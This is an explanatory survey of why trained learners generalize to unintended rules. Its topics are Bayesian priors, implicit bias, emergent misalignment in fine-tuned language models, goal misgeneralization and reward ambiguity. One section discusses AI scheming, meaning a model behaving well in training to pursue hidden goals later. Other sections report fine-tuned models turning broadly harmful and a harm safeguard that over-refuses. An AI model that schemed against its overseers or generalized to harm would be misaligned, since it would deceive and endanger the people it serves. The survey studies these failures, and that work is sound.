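Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the free energy formula to alignment. Good conduct may require many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that satisfies the specification on most training inputs may be much simpler. They argue that a Bayesian learner can then prefer the shortcut even if the data identifies good conduct as the single best solution. If the shortcut's loss is higher by Δℓ and its λ is lower by Δλ, the posterior favors it as long as

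n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ.

Suppose Δλ is 5 and Δℓ is 0.0001 nats per example, as it would be if the shortcut did 1 nat worse on one example in 10,000. With 100,000 examples, the shortcut's extra loss totals 10 nats and its advantage from simplicity is 58 nats, so the posterior strongly favors it. The two solutions are equally probable at about 671,000 examples. With a million, the extra loss is 100 nats and the advantage is 69, so the posterior favors the accurate solution.

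More data helps here because the two solutions disagree on some training examples. The crossover comes late when those examples are rare, and it never comes for a grue-like rule, because Δℓ is zero. The argument also assumes that the good solution is the more complex one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give reasons for expecting this, but nobody has measured λ for "good conduct" in a large model. In an experiment they cite, however, small networks trained on regression problems first approached a solution that generalized and had the smaller λ, and only later moved to one that memorized.

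The theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but real training is not Bayesian. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples. The theory applies to SGD only by analogy, so researchers have begun to test its predictions directly.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to use λ to steer small networks between two rules that agree on all the training data. The networks classified strings of parentheses as correctly formed or not. One rule checks that the parentheses nest properly, and the other only checks whether there are as many opening as closing ones. The training data left out every string on which the rules disagree, such as ")(". On such strings, 100 networks were right 31 percent of the time on average, and most had learned the second rule.

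Wang and Murfet then estimated which training strings would raise λ for each rule, and added more of them. Adding strings that were hard for the nesting rule raised λ for nesting networks and barely changed it for counting networks. All 100 retrained networks then learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4 percent on the omitted strings. They also added strings meant to make counting harder, and average accuracy rose to 49.7 percent. This worked in a way they had not predicted, with λ falling for both rules but more for nesting.

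Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so training data can influence a grue-like choice without containing any example that separates the two rules. To find the right strings, however, Wang and Murfet needed networks that had already learned each rule. They identified these networks by testing them on the omitted strings, but developers have no such test for how a model behaves when nobody is observing it.

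*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on a grid where the cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. Over one training run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left region, collecting the cheese on the way if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, the regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose, as the theory predicts. But in every run, λ drifted down during the last stage while the mouse's behavior hardly changed. λ therefore depends on how the weights carry out a policy as well as on the policy itself, which makes it harder to assign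 a single complexity to a behavior such as being helpful. Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relation between the Bayesian posterior and SGD is still an open problem.

### Counting schemers

Disagreement about priors also underlies a dispute over scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training as a way of pursuing other goals later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a counting argument for expecting scheming. According to this argument, a system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well during training, so many more possible goals lead to good scores through scheming than without it. A system that scores well is therefore likely to be a schemer, unless something in training favors goals that don't lead to scheming. Carlsmith distinguished this strict version from a "hazy" one, in which the large number of ways to be a schemer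 is only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. If every labeling of new photos were equally likely, as in Wolpert's no-free-lunch average, a trained network would label them no better than chance, but it does far better. They think the mistake is giving every possibility equal weight.

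Bayes' rule shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose N scheming rules fit the training data, each with a description b bits longer than that of the one rule that doesn't scheme. The odds of scheming are then

N × 2^(−b).

With 1,000 such rules and b = 10, the odds of scheming are about even. With a million rules and the same b, they are about 977 to 1 in favor of it. With 1,000 rules and b = 30, they are about a million to one against it. The strict counting argument uses a uniform prior, which sets b to zero. Belrose and Pope are right that this is unjustified, but that doesn't show that the real prior favors honest systems.

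Their comparison is also limited because people chose today's architectures and training methods partly for their success on held-out photos. As with the red pixel, that success is little evidence about rules that differ only outside the training distribution, and a careful schemer would follow such a rule. Nobody has good estimates of N or b for real systems, so we can't calculate a probability of scheming from the counting argument alone.

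### Acting on every plausible theory

A system could keep all the rules that fit the training data equally well and avoid any action that one of them predicts to be harmful. Bengio and colleagues develop this idea into a guarantee. They compare the system to a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which theory is correct, the safe course is to use the highest estimate of harm from any credible member.

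Let P(τ*) be the prior probability of the true theory τ*. Choose an allowed failure probability δ and a cutoff α smaller than δ · P(τ*). At each moment, list the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. The theorem then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every moment and every possible action:

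true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

1. When the learner sees an observation z, the posterior of the true theory is multiplied by P*(z)/P(z), where P* is the true theory's prediction and P is the learner's overall prediction.
2. The inverse of that posterior is therefore multiplied by P(z)/P*(z). The average of this factor over observations from the true theory is at most the sum of P(z), which is at most 1, so the inverse does not rise on average.
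3. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory thus never falls below δ · P(τ*).
4. This is more than α, and no group of theories has a combined probability above 1, so the true theory is always among those kept. The highest estimate of harm is then at least as high as the true one.

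Unlike most of the guarantees discussed so far, the proof does not assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent draws, but it requires each theory to predict a different distribution of data, which excludes grue by assumption.

In the harm-recording example, the cautious learner with a small enough cutoff keeps both "harm occurs" and "the records show harm" for as long as the records are accurate. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the learner can refuse to tamper even the first time, before any data has separated the two theories.

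The drawback is that the learner becomes more cautious as the prior probability of the true theory falls. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 100 and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, its prior is about 10^(−30), and the learner has to keep theories with almost no support. Some of these will predict that a harmless action is disastrous. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe actions could reduce it.

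An experiment tested the idea on a simulated machine with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high. The learner considered 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at first. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the harm estimates of all the theories.

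### When no hypothesis is true

The harm bound fails completely if P(τ*) is zero. Requiring P(τ*) to be positive is the Bayesian form of the realizability assumption in classical learning theory, and it is hard to satisfy. A learner that is part of the world would need a hypothesis describing the whole world exactly, including the learner's own computations. If the prior excludes the truth and the data consists of independent draws, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth on the training distribution, which may be far from it elsewhere.

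Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI alignment research podcast, Kosoy describes it as a framework for handling non-realizability in reinforcement learning. It builds on imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, called a credal set. The framework's basic objects, infradistributions, generalize credal sets (nLab, *infra-Bayesianism*).

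In the simplest version, the agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose a bet costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if a coin lands heads. A Bayesian who puts the chance of heads at 0.55 expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. An agent that knows only that the chance is between 0.4 and 0.7 has a worst-case expected loss of 10 cents, so it declines.

A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A self-driving car's hypothesis might model its brakes precisely but allow other drivers to do anything physically possible. The true world only has to lie inside the set, so the car doesn't need an exact model of every driver. The aim is to guarantee that the agent eventually does about as well as the best worst-case result that a correct partial hypothesis allows.

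*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents infra-Bayesianism as a solution to misspecified priors, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* begins a newer introduction to the theory. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly right with the weaker assumption that some partial hypothesis is right about what it describes. But the agent still needs a prior over partial hypotheses, and two of them can agree on all the training data and differ about what comes afterwards. The training data then leaves their relative odds unchanged, as it does for ordinary rules. A looser hypothesis that allows both continuations avoids the choice, but the agent has to plan for the worse of the two, and if the hypothesis allows almost anything, no action looks much better than the others.

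## Which rule trained networks choose on unseen inputs

Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting a single setting of the weights, step by step, to reduce the training loss. It doesn't assign a probability to every rule the network could represent, as a prior does. When many settings fit the data perfectly, the one it reaches depends on the starting point, the architecture and how it takes its steps. Gradient descent therefore favors some settings over others, which theorists call its implicit bias. They have worked out this bias exactly for a few simple models, but for language models the evidence is almost entirely experimental.

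### Maximum margin in linear classifiers

A linear classifier answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted total of the features. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, assume that some choice of weights gets every training example right. The margin of an example is its total multiplied by its correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights even after the last training error has gone. Doubling every weight changes no answers, though, so only the direction of the weights matters. The theorem states that this direction converges to that of

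ŵ = the shortest list of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1,

where "shortest" means having the smallest sum of squares. This is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Gradient descent approaches it from any starting point, although the loss contains no term for distance. The argument runs roughly as follows.

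1. Each training example pulls the weights toward giving it a larger margin, and the strength of the pull shrinks like e^(−margin).
2. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins therefore come to supply almost all of the pull.
3. In the long run the weights are a sum of positive multiples of those few examples. This is exactly the condition that identifies the maximum-margin classifier.

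In the cat-and-dog example, let x₁ be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let x₂ be 1 for a red pixel and −1 for a yellow one. Every training photo has x₂ = 1. The dogs require w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and the cats require w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1, so the shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (1, 0). If w₂ drifts above zero, the cats have the smaller margin, and training on them pushes w₂ back down. The classifier therefore ignores the pixel and classifies the yellow-pixel photos correctly.

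The maximum-margin principle does less well with a cue that varies along with the label. Suppose x₁ describes an animal's shape and x₂ its background, and the training photos are cows on grass, recorded as (1, 2), and camels in deserts, recorded as (−1, −2). The only requirement is w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is (0.2, 0.4). A cow in a desert is (1, −2), which scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier calls it a camel. Recording the same backgrounds as ±0.5 instead of ±2 changes only the units, but the solution becomes (0.8, 0.4) and the same cow scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is correct. So although the principle discards a constant cue in these examples, it gives no protection against a correlated one. Aaronson and colleagues left open what role it plays in OOD generalization.

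The result also depends on the algorithm. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, converges with small enough steps to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the first version of the cow example, that solution is (0, 0.5), which uses only the background. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, also changes which solution training favors. Convergence is so slow that real training stops well short of the limit. Between a thousand steps and a million, the loss falls by a factor of about a thousand, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically only halves.

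### The lowest-degree rule

No linear classifier can represent x XOR y, so the theorem doesn't show whether gradient descent would avoid it. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies models that can represent such rules. Each input is a list of features that are each 1 or −1. The training data contains every possible input outside a held-out region, and the network fits the training data perfectly. Sample size is therefore not an issue, and only the implicit bias determines what the network does in the held-out region.

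Any function of such features can be written in exactly one way as a sum of terms, each a coefficient multiplied by a product of different features. A term's degree is the number of features in it. XOR becomes a product in this notation, so the two pixel rules are x₁, of degree 1, and x₁x₂, of degree 2. Abbe and colleagues compare two rules by summing the squared coefficients at each degree. The rule with the smaller sum at the highest degree ranks lower, and ties are broken at the next degree down. Exactly one rule that fits the training data ranks lowest, and they call it the min-degree interpolator. They find that several kinds of network learn it, or something close to it.

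In the pixel example, the lowest-degree rule is x₁, which is the desired one. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that the lowest-degree rule never depends on a feature that was fixed throughout training. If every training example were observed, a network biased toward lowest-degree rules would learn "be helpful" rather than "be helpful while observed". Like a learner that prefers sparse rules, it would also ignore a fixed feature that good behavior does depend on.

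The lowest-degree rule can also be wrong when no feature is fixed. Suppose three people vote for (1) or against (−1) a proposal, and the network has to learn the majority decision:

majority = ½ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote against. The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is therefore 0 on every training example, and adding any multiple of it to the rule leaves the fit perfect. Adding ½x₃ times this product cancels the degree-3 term and gives

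½ (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃),

which has degree 2. Now let voters 1 and 2 both vote against. The proposal should fail however the third person votes, but the new formula reduces to 2x₃ − 1. This is 1 when voter 3 is in favor, so the proposal passes by one vote to two. When voter 3 is against, the formula gives −3, which has the right sign but is not the answer −1 that the network learned to give. The lower-degree rule isn't even shorter to describe than "count the votes". It is simpler only in the sense that matters to the network.

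The random features model, a network whose first layer stays random while training adjusts only the output weights, shows where this sense comes from. With d input features, any product of k features appears in each random neuron's output with only a small coefficient, whose square is about d^(−k). Building a degree-k term from these neurons therefore requires output weights with a squared size of about d^k. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data, so it favors lower-degree terms. With 1,000 features, replacing a degree-2 term with a degree-1 term reduces the required squared size by a factor of about 1,000.

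The evidence is much stronger for some architectures than for others:

| Model | Evidence for the lowest-degree bias | Conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Proved | Needs a rule that uses few of many features, and very many neurons; weaker with ReLUs |
| Diagonal linear network | Proved | Linear rule, one fixed feature, small starting weights |
| Two-layer linear network | Proved | As above, with a further condition on the starting weights |
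| Deeper linear networks | Conjectured, with supporting experiments | Small starting weights |
| Encoder-only transformer | Observed | Can fade when the input has almost no irrelevant features |
| Ordinary network with four hidden layers | Observed in part | Keeps some of the higher-degree rule |
| Transformer with causal attention | Observed for most placements of the features | Can disappear for others |

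The last row matters most for language models, which usually have causal attention, where each position in the text can draw only on earlier ones. Abbe and colleagues trained small transformers of this kind on the product of two features out of 16, with one of the two fixed at 1. When the fixed feature came second in the list and the other first, the network learned the degree-1 rule almost exactly. When they swapped the two, it learned a mixture with a coefficient of 0.55 on the product. Telling the network each feature's position reduced that coefficient to 0.17. The theory doesn't explain the difference, which Abbe and colleagues leave to future work.

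They use the bias to explain why networks often fail on inputs longer than those in training. Suppose the task is to multiply 15 features, each either 1 or −1, and no training example has more than 10 features equal to −1. Some rule of degree 10 or less then fits all the training data, and a network biased toward the lowest-degree rule learns that rule instead of the full product.

Designers can partly correct the bias by penalizing rules that lack symmetry. In one task, rotating the features around a ring didn't change the intended rule's output, but it did change the lowest-degree rule's output. Penalizing the transformer for changing its answer under any reordering of the features reduced its average squared error on the held-out region from 8.14 to 0.95. This penalty favored more symmetry than the intended rule has, since most reorderings change that rule's output, but the network still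 recovered most of the degree-3 term it had lost without the penalty.

### Simple features crowd out better ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) describe earlier experiments that used images, ordinary networks and a different measure of simplicity. They call a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the two classes using that feature alone. They built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predict the label perfectly, and trained networks of several designs on them. To find out which features a network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones changed almost nothing. The result was the same with one simple feature and 249 complex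 ones.

In an image version, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photo of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified the pictures perfectly using only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4 percent accuracy when given only the vehicle photos. A user who cared about vehicles would have seen perfect test scores even though the network did not use the vehicles at all.

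The bias can persist when it lowers accuracy. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict at most 95 percent of labels, while each complex feature predicted all of them. Networks trained on the complex features alone got every test example right. With the simple feature included, they got about 95 percent right, and shuffling that feature lowered their accuracy to 50 percent. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) fixed the problem.

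These networks did not maximize the margin, since using every feature would have put the boundary much further from the data. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple and one slightly more complex feature. After a small number of training steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, and its weights on the complex feature have barely moved. Soudry and colleagues' theorem describes a linear classifier after unlimited training, so the two results don't conflict, but neither alone is enough to predict what a practical network will do.

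The datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that misleading cues in real data are usually the simple ones. They also defined simplicity for features they had constructed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such work lacked a general definition of a feature and give a rigorous one for networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody has an equivalent definition for language models, where it would have to cover features such as "be helpful".

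### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models that already had safety training, which meant training them further on a smaller dataset of coding requests answered with code containing security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts as well. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

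The effect apparently depended on what the code implied about its writer. In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so coding data alone was not responsible. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational did not produce it either, so the vulnerabilities alone were not responsible.

Two rules fit the insecure-code data: "write insecure code when asked for code" and "do harm whatever the request". They agree on every training example because every example is a coding request. The models moved toward the second, unconditional rule. The conditional rule is the safer one here, whereas with grue-like rules it is usually the less safe one.

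Later work found the effect with many other kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, by collecting eight answers to each of 168 prompts from other domains. Between 26.8 and 34.5 percent of the answers were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misalignment from 0 to 40.7 percent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports the effect in reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced it by removing a model's refusals in one narrow domain. A related paper by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization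 and Inductive Backdoors*, covers other cases in which narrow training data changes behavior broadly.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was generally stronger in larger ones (a correlation of 0.67). Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the task performance. This suggests that a model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned, at least at first.

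Some of the disagreement may come from how misalignment is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the measured rate for the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. To separate the two, the paper pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. Harmless data can also cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The lowest-rated answers caused more broad misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from the loss of earlier safety training, which any further training can erode.

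### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. To look for a narrower solution, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that had both a lower training loss than another run and better behavior on unrelated questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they asked more questions. In most cases, models with lower training loss were more misaligned on those questions. Because the search covered only one model and one dataset, and every schedule used the same loss, it doesn't show that a narrow solution can't be reached.

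A linear model shows simply why the broad solution might be easier. Represent each prompt by two numbers, one for what all requests for help share and one for whether it asks for code. Let a coding request be (3, 1) and any other request (3, 0), and suppose that fine-tuning has to raise the "harmful" score of coding requests by 1. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent on a squared loss, when started from zero, finds the smallest weights that fit. If it starts from an existing model, it likewise finds the smallest change to the weights that fits. Here that change is (0.3, 0.1), which raises the score of coding requests by 1 and that of other requests by 0.9. Raising only the score of coding requests would take the change (0, 1), which is about 3.2 times as large. The broad solution needs a smaller change because the two kinds of request share most of their representation.

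Some evidence from real models is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed a model's activations, the numbers its neurons compute, and found that activations shifted in similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts. By one of their measures, the shifts were more similar when a test prompt's activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also seeks an explanation in how similarly the original model represents different data, and objects to describing models as if they were people.

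Most other explanations do refer to character. A model trained on human text has learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, and on this account fine-tuning on harmful answers makes it act more like a harmful one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" feature in the activations. Strengthening or weakening such features makes a model more or less misaligned, and fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in previously aligned models. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

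*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any fine-tuning and compares their effects with those of random directions. This addresses the objection that a feature found in a misaligned model might only describe the misalignment. The paper proposes that the existing directions make the broad solution easy to learn. This persona account is compatible with the linear picture, since a persona could be the component shared by answers to many different requests.

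In both accounts, the outcome depends on what the model learned earlier, and experiments confirm this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched several times between earlier and later copies. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way after a particular opening text. Earlier training on a different behavior made the new behavior spread more widely to other contexts.

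### Whether theory predicted the results

None of the formal results described here predicted emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues found it, though the lowest-degree result can account for it in hindsight. Every example in the insecure-code data is a coding request, and the lowest-degree rule ignores features that never vary, so the harmful behavior should spread to all other requests. But the same reasoning applies to all 12 models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and to every saved copy in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, and many of those did not behave as it predicts. The proofs also cover only networks that start from zero, small or random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already has complex behavior.

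Simplicity is an even more flexible explanation. If the models had stayed harmless outside coding, someone could have called that the simple outcome because it changes the model's behavior in fewer situations. To predict the outcome from simplicity, researchers would need a measure they could compute for both rules before fine-tuning. No such measure exists yet for models of this size, and singular learning theory's λ has so far passed tests of such predictions only in small networks.

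Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on test prompts, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how badly it would answer each prompt afterwards. These predictions explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between prompts. But to fit the prediction formula, they needed scores from models that were already misaligned.

The most successful predictions come from an empirical regularity. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other subjects. They also ran a version with flattering answers in place of unsafe ones. The rates follow

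Φ⁻¹(rate outside the training domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside it),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For each pair of domains, one line fitted all five models well, whatever the step size, the length of training or the strength of weight decay. Those settings mostly moved a model along the line, so they reduced unsafe advice elsewhere only by reducing it in the training domain as well.

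The slope, β, depended on which layers could change during training. For models trained on medical advice and asked about home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the bottom three layers could change and 0.37 when only the top three could. If both lines passed through 50 percent on each axis, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 90 percent of the time would give unsafe repair advice 79 percent of the time in the first case and 68 percent in the second. Flattery spread almost completely to other subjects regardless of which layers could change.

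Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the line on models they had left out when fitting it. It explained a median of 94 percent of the variation for flattery but only 67 percent for unsafe advice. For one pair of domains, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The line can make predictions about new models, unlike the explanations fitted after the fact. But nobody has used a theory of gradient descent to derive its slope or intercept from a model's architecture and data. Developers can estimate the slope and intercept only by fine-tuning other models and measuring their misbehavior in the domain they want to predict.

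## When the thing learned is a goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward, to train agents to play it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels, next to a wall, but in the test levels it could be anywhere the character could reach.

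In the test levels, the agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, just as x and x XOR y had given the same answer for every photo with a red pixel.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. The reward function was correct throughout.

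An agent's choices, unlike a classifier's, also affect the inputs it receives next. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog still gets the same next photo, but an agent that turns the wrong way enters a different part of the level, and a skilled agent can go a long way in the wrong direction. An error in the agent's goal can therefore change the test distribution as well as its actions.

### What the agents learned

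The share of coins collected is a poor guide to what an agent is pursuing. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it.

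Langosco and colleagues examined what their agents had learned to pursue instead of the coin. Each agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An actor that pursued the situations the critic rated highly would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases the actor moved right through it and kept going. The same training process had thus produced two different substitutes for the coin, reaching the end of the level for the critic and moving right for the actor. The part of an agent that estimates value may therefore not reveal the goal the agent acts on.

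They found similar failures in three maze games:

| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | The agent goes to the top-right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent goes to the gem 89 percent of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before opening the last chest |

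The key collector sometimes even tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward, but collecting keys and opening chests did not. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn such a proxy because it gets more frequent feedback on the proxy, or because the proxy uses simpler features.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. The weight ratio may explain this, since every kind of test level was now at least 2 percent as likely in training as in testing, so enough training could expose a policy that failed on those levels. But in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level also learned to find it everywhere else. Coins further left still had zero probability in training,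 so this generalization must have come from the network's inductive biases. Those biases helped less in the cheese maze, where agents kept using location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

### Many rewards for one behavior

Suppose a robot moves around a building with 100 rooms and earns a reward at each step that depends on the room it is in. Two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, agree on rooms 1 to 99, the best of which is worth 1. Room 100, which is locked during training, is worth 0 under R₁ and 2 under R₂. The robot would go to the same room in training under either function, so we can't tell from its training behavior which one it is maximizing.

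Now someone unlocks the door. If the developers intended R₁ but the robot maximizes R₂, it goes to room 100 and stays there, earning 0 per step under R₁ instead of 1. A classifier that was wrong only about room 100 would misjudge 1 percent of photos if each room appeared equally often, but the robot spends nearly all its time in that room because R₂ is too high there. If R₂ were −5 in that room, the two rewards would still disagree, but the robot would never go in.

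Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from an expert's behavior. Researchers have known since at least Ng and Russell's work in 2000 that more than one reward function can fit the same behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with various kinds of data, even when the amount of data is unlimited.

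Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, a designer could assign each room a height, then add reward when the robot climbs and subtract the same amount when it comes back down. These changes cancel on any round trip, so they don't affect which behavior is best. With a suitable adjustment, this also works when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy uses every optimal action, it determines the reward exactly up to changes that preserve the set of optimal actions. Any reward that fits such a policy is therefore enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment.

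An error in a learned reward may not show until the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button opens a left or a right door with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. A learned reward of 101 for the left door and −99 for the right also averages 1, so data that depends only on the expected reward of each action can't distinguish the two rewards. If the left door opens 60 percent of the time after release, the true average is still 1, but the learned average is 0.6 × 101 − 0.4 × 99 = 21. Other pairs of learned rewards that average 1 before release could produce any average after it.

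Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between training and use, the learned reward can fit the training data and still give that action any expected value in the new environment. The result covers many kinds of data, including the behavior of a perfect expert, but it requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

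Comparisons can reveal more if raters make fewer mistakes when the gap in reward is larger. For example, raters choosing between two pieces of behavior might pick the better one 73 percent of the time for a gap of 1 and 88 percent for a gap of 2. We can then infer the size of the gap from how often they make mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between behavior sequences of every length, determine the reward for everything that can happen in the training environment. But this result depends heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes, which real raters may not follow. The comparisons also don't determine the reward for events that are impossible in training but possible later.

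### Preferences and mistakes

To infer a person's reward from their behavior, a learner has to assume how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when nobody knows how well they pursue it. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into behavior and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π = p(R), and different pairs of planner and reward can produce the same behavior. For example, someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose.

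Any reward fits any behavior, because one possible planner produces the policy π whatever the reward is. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since such a planner can produce that behavior too.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails by constructing three absurd explanations of π:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner produces π regardless.
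- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

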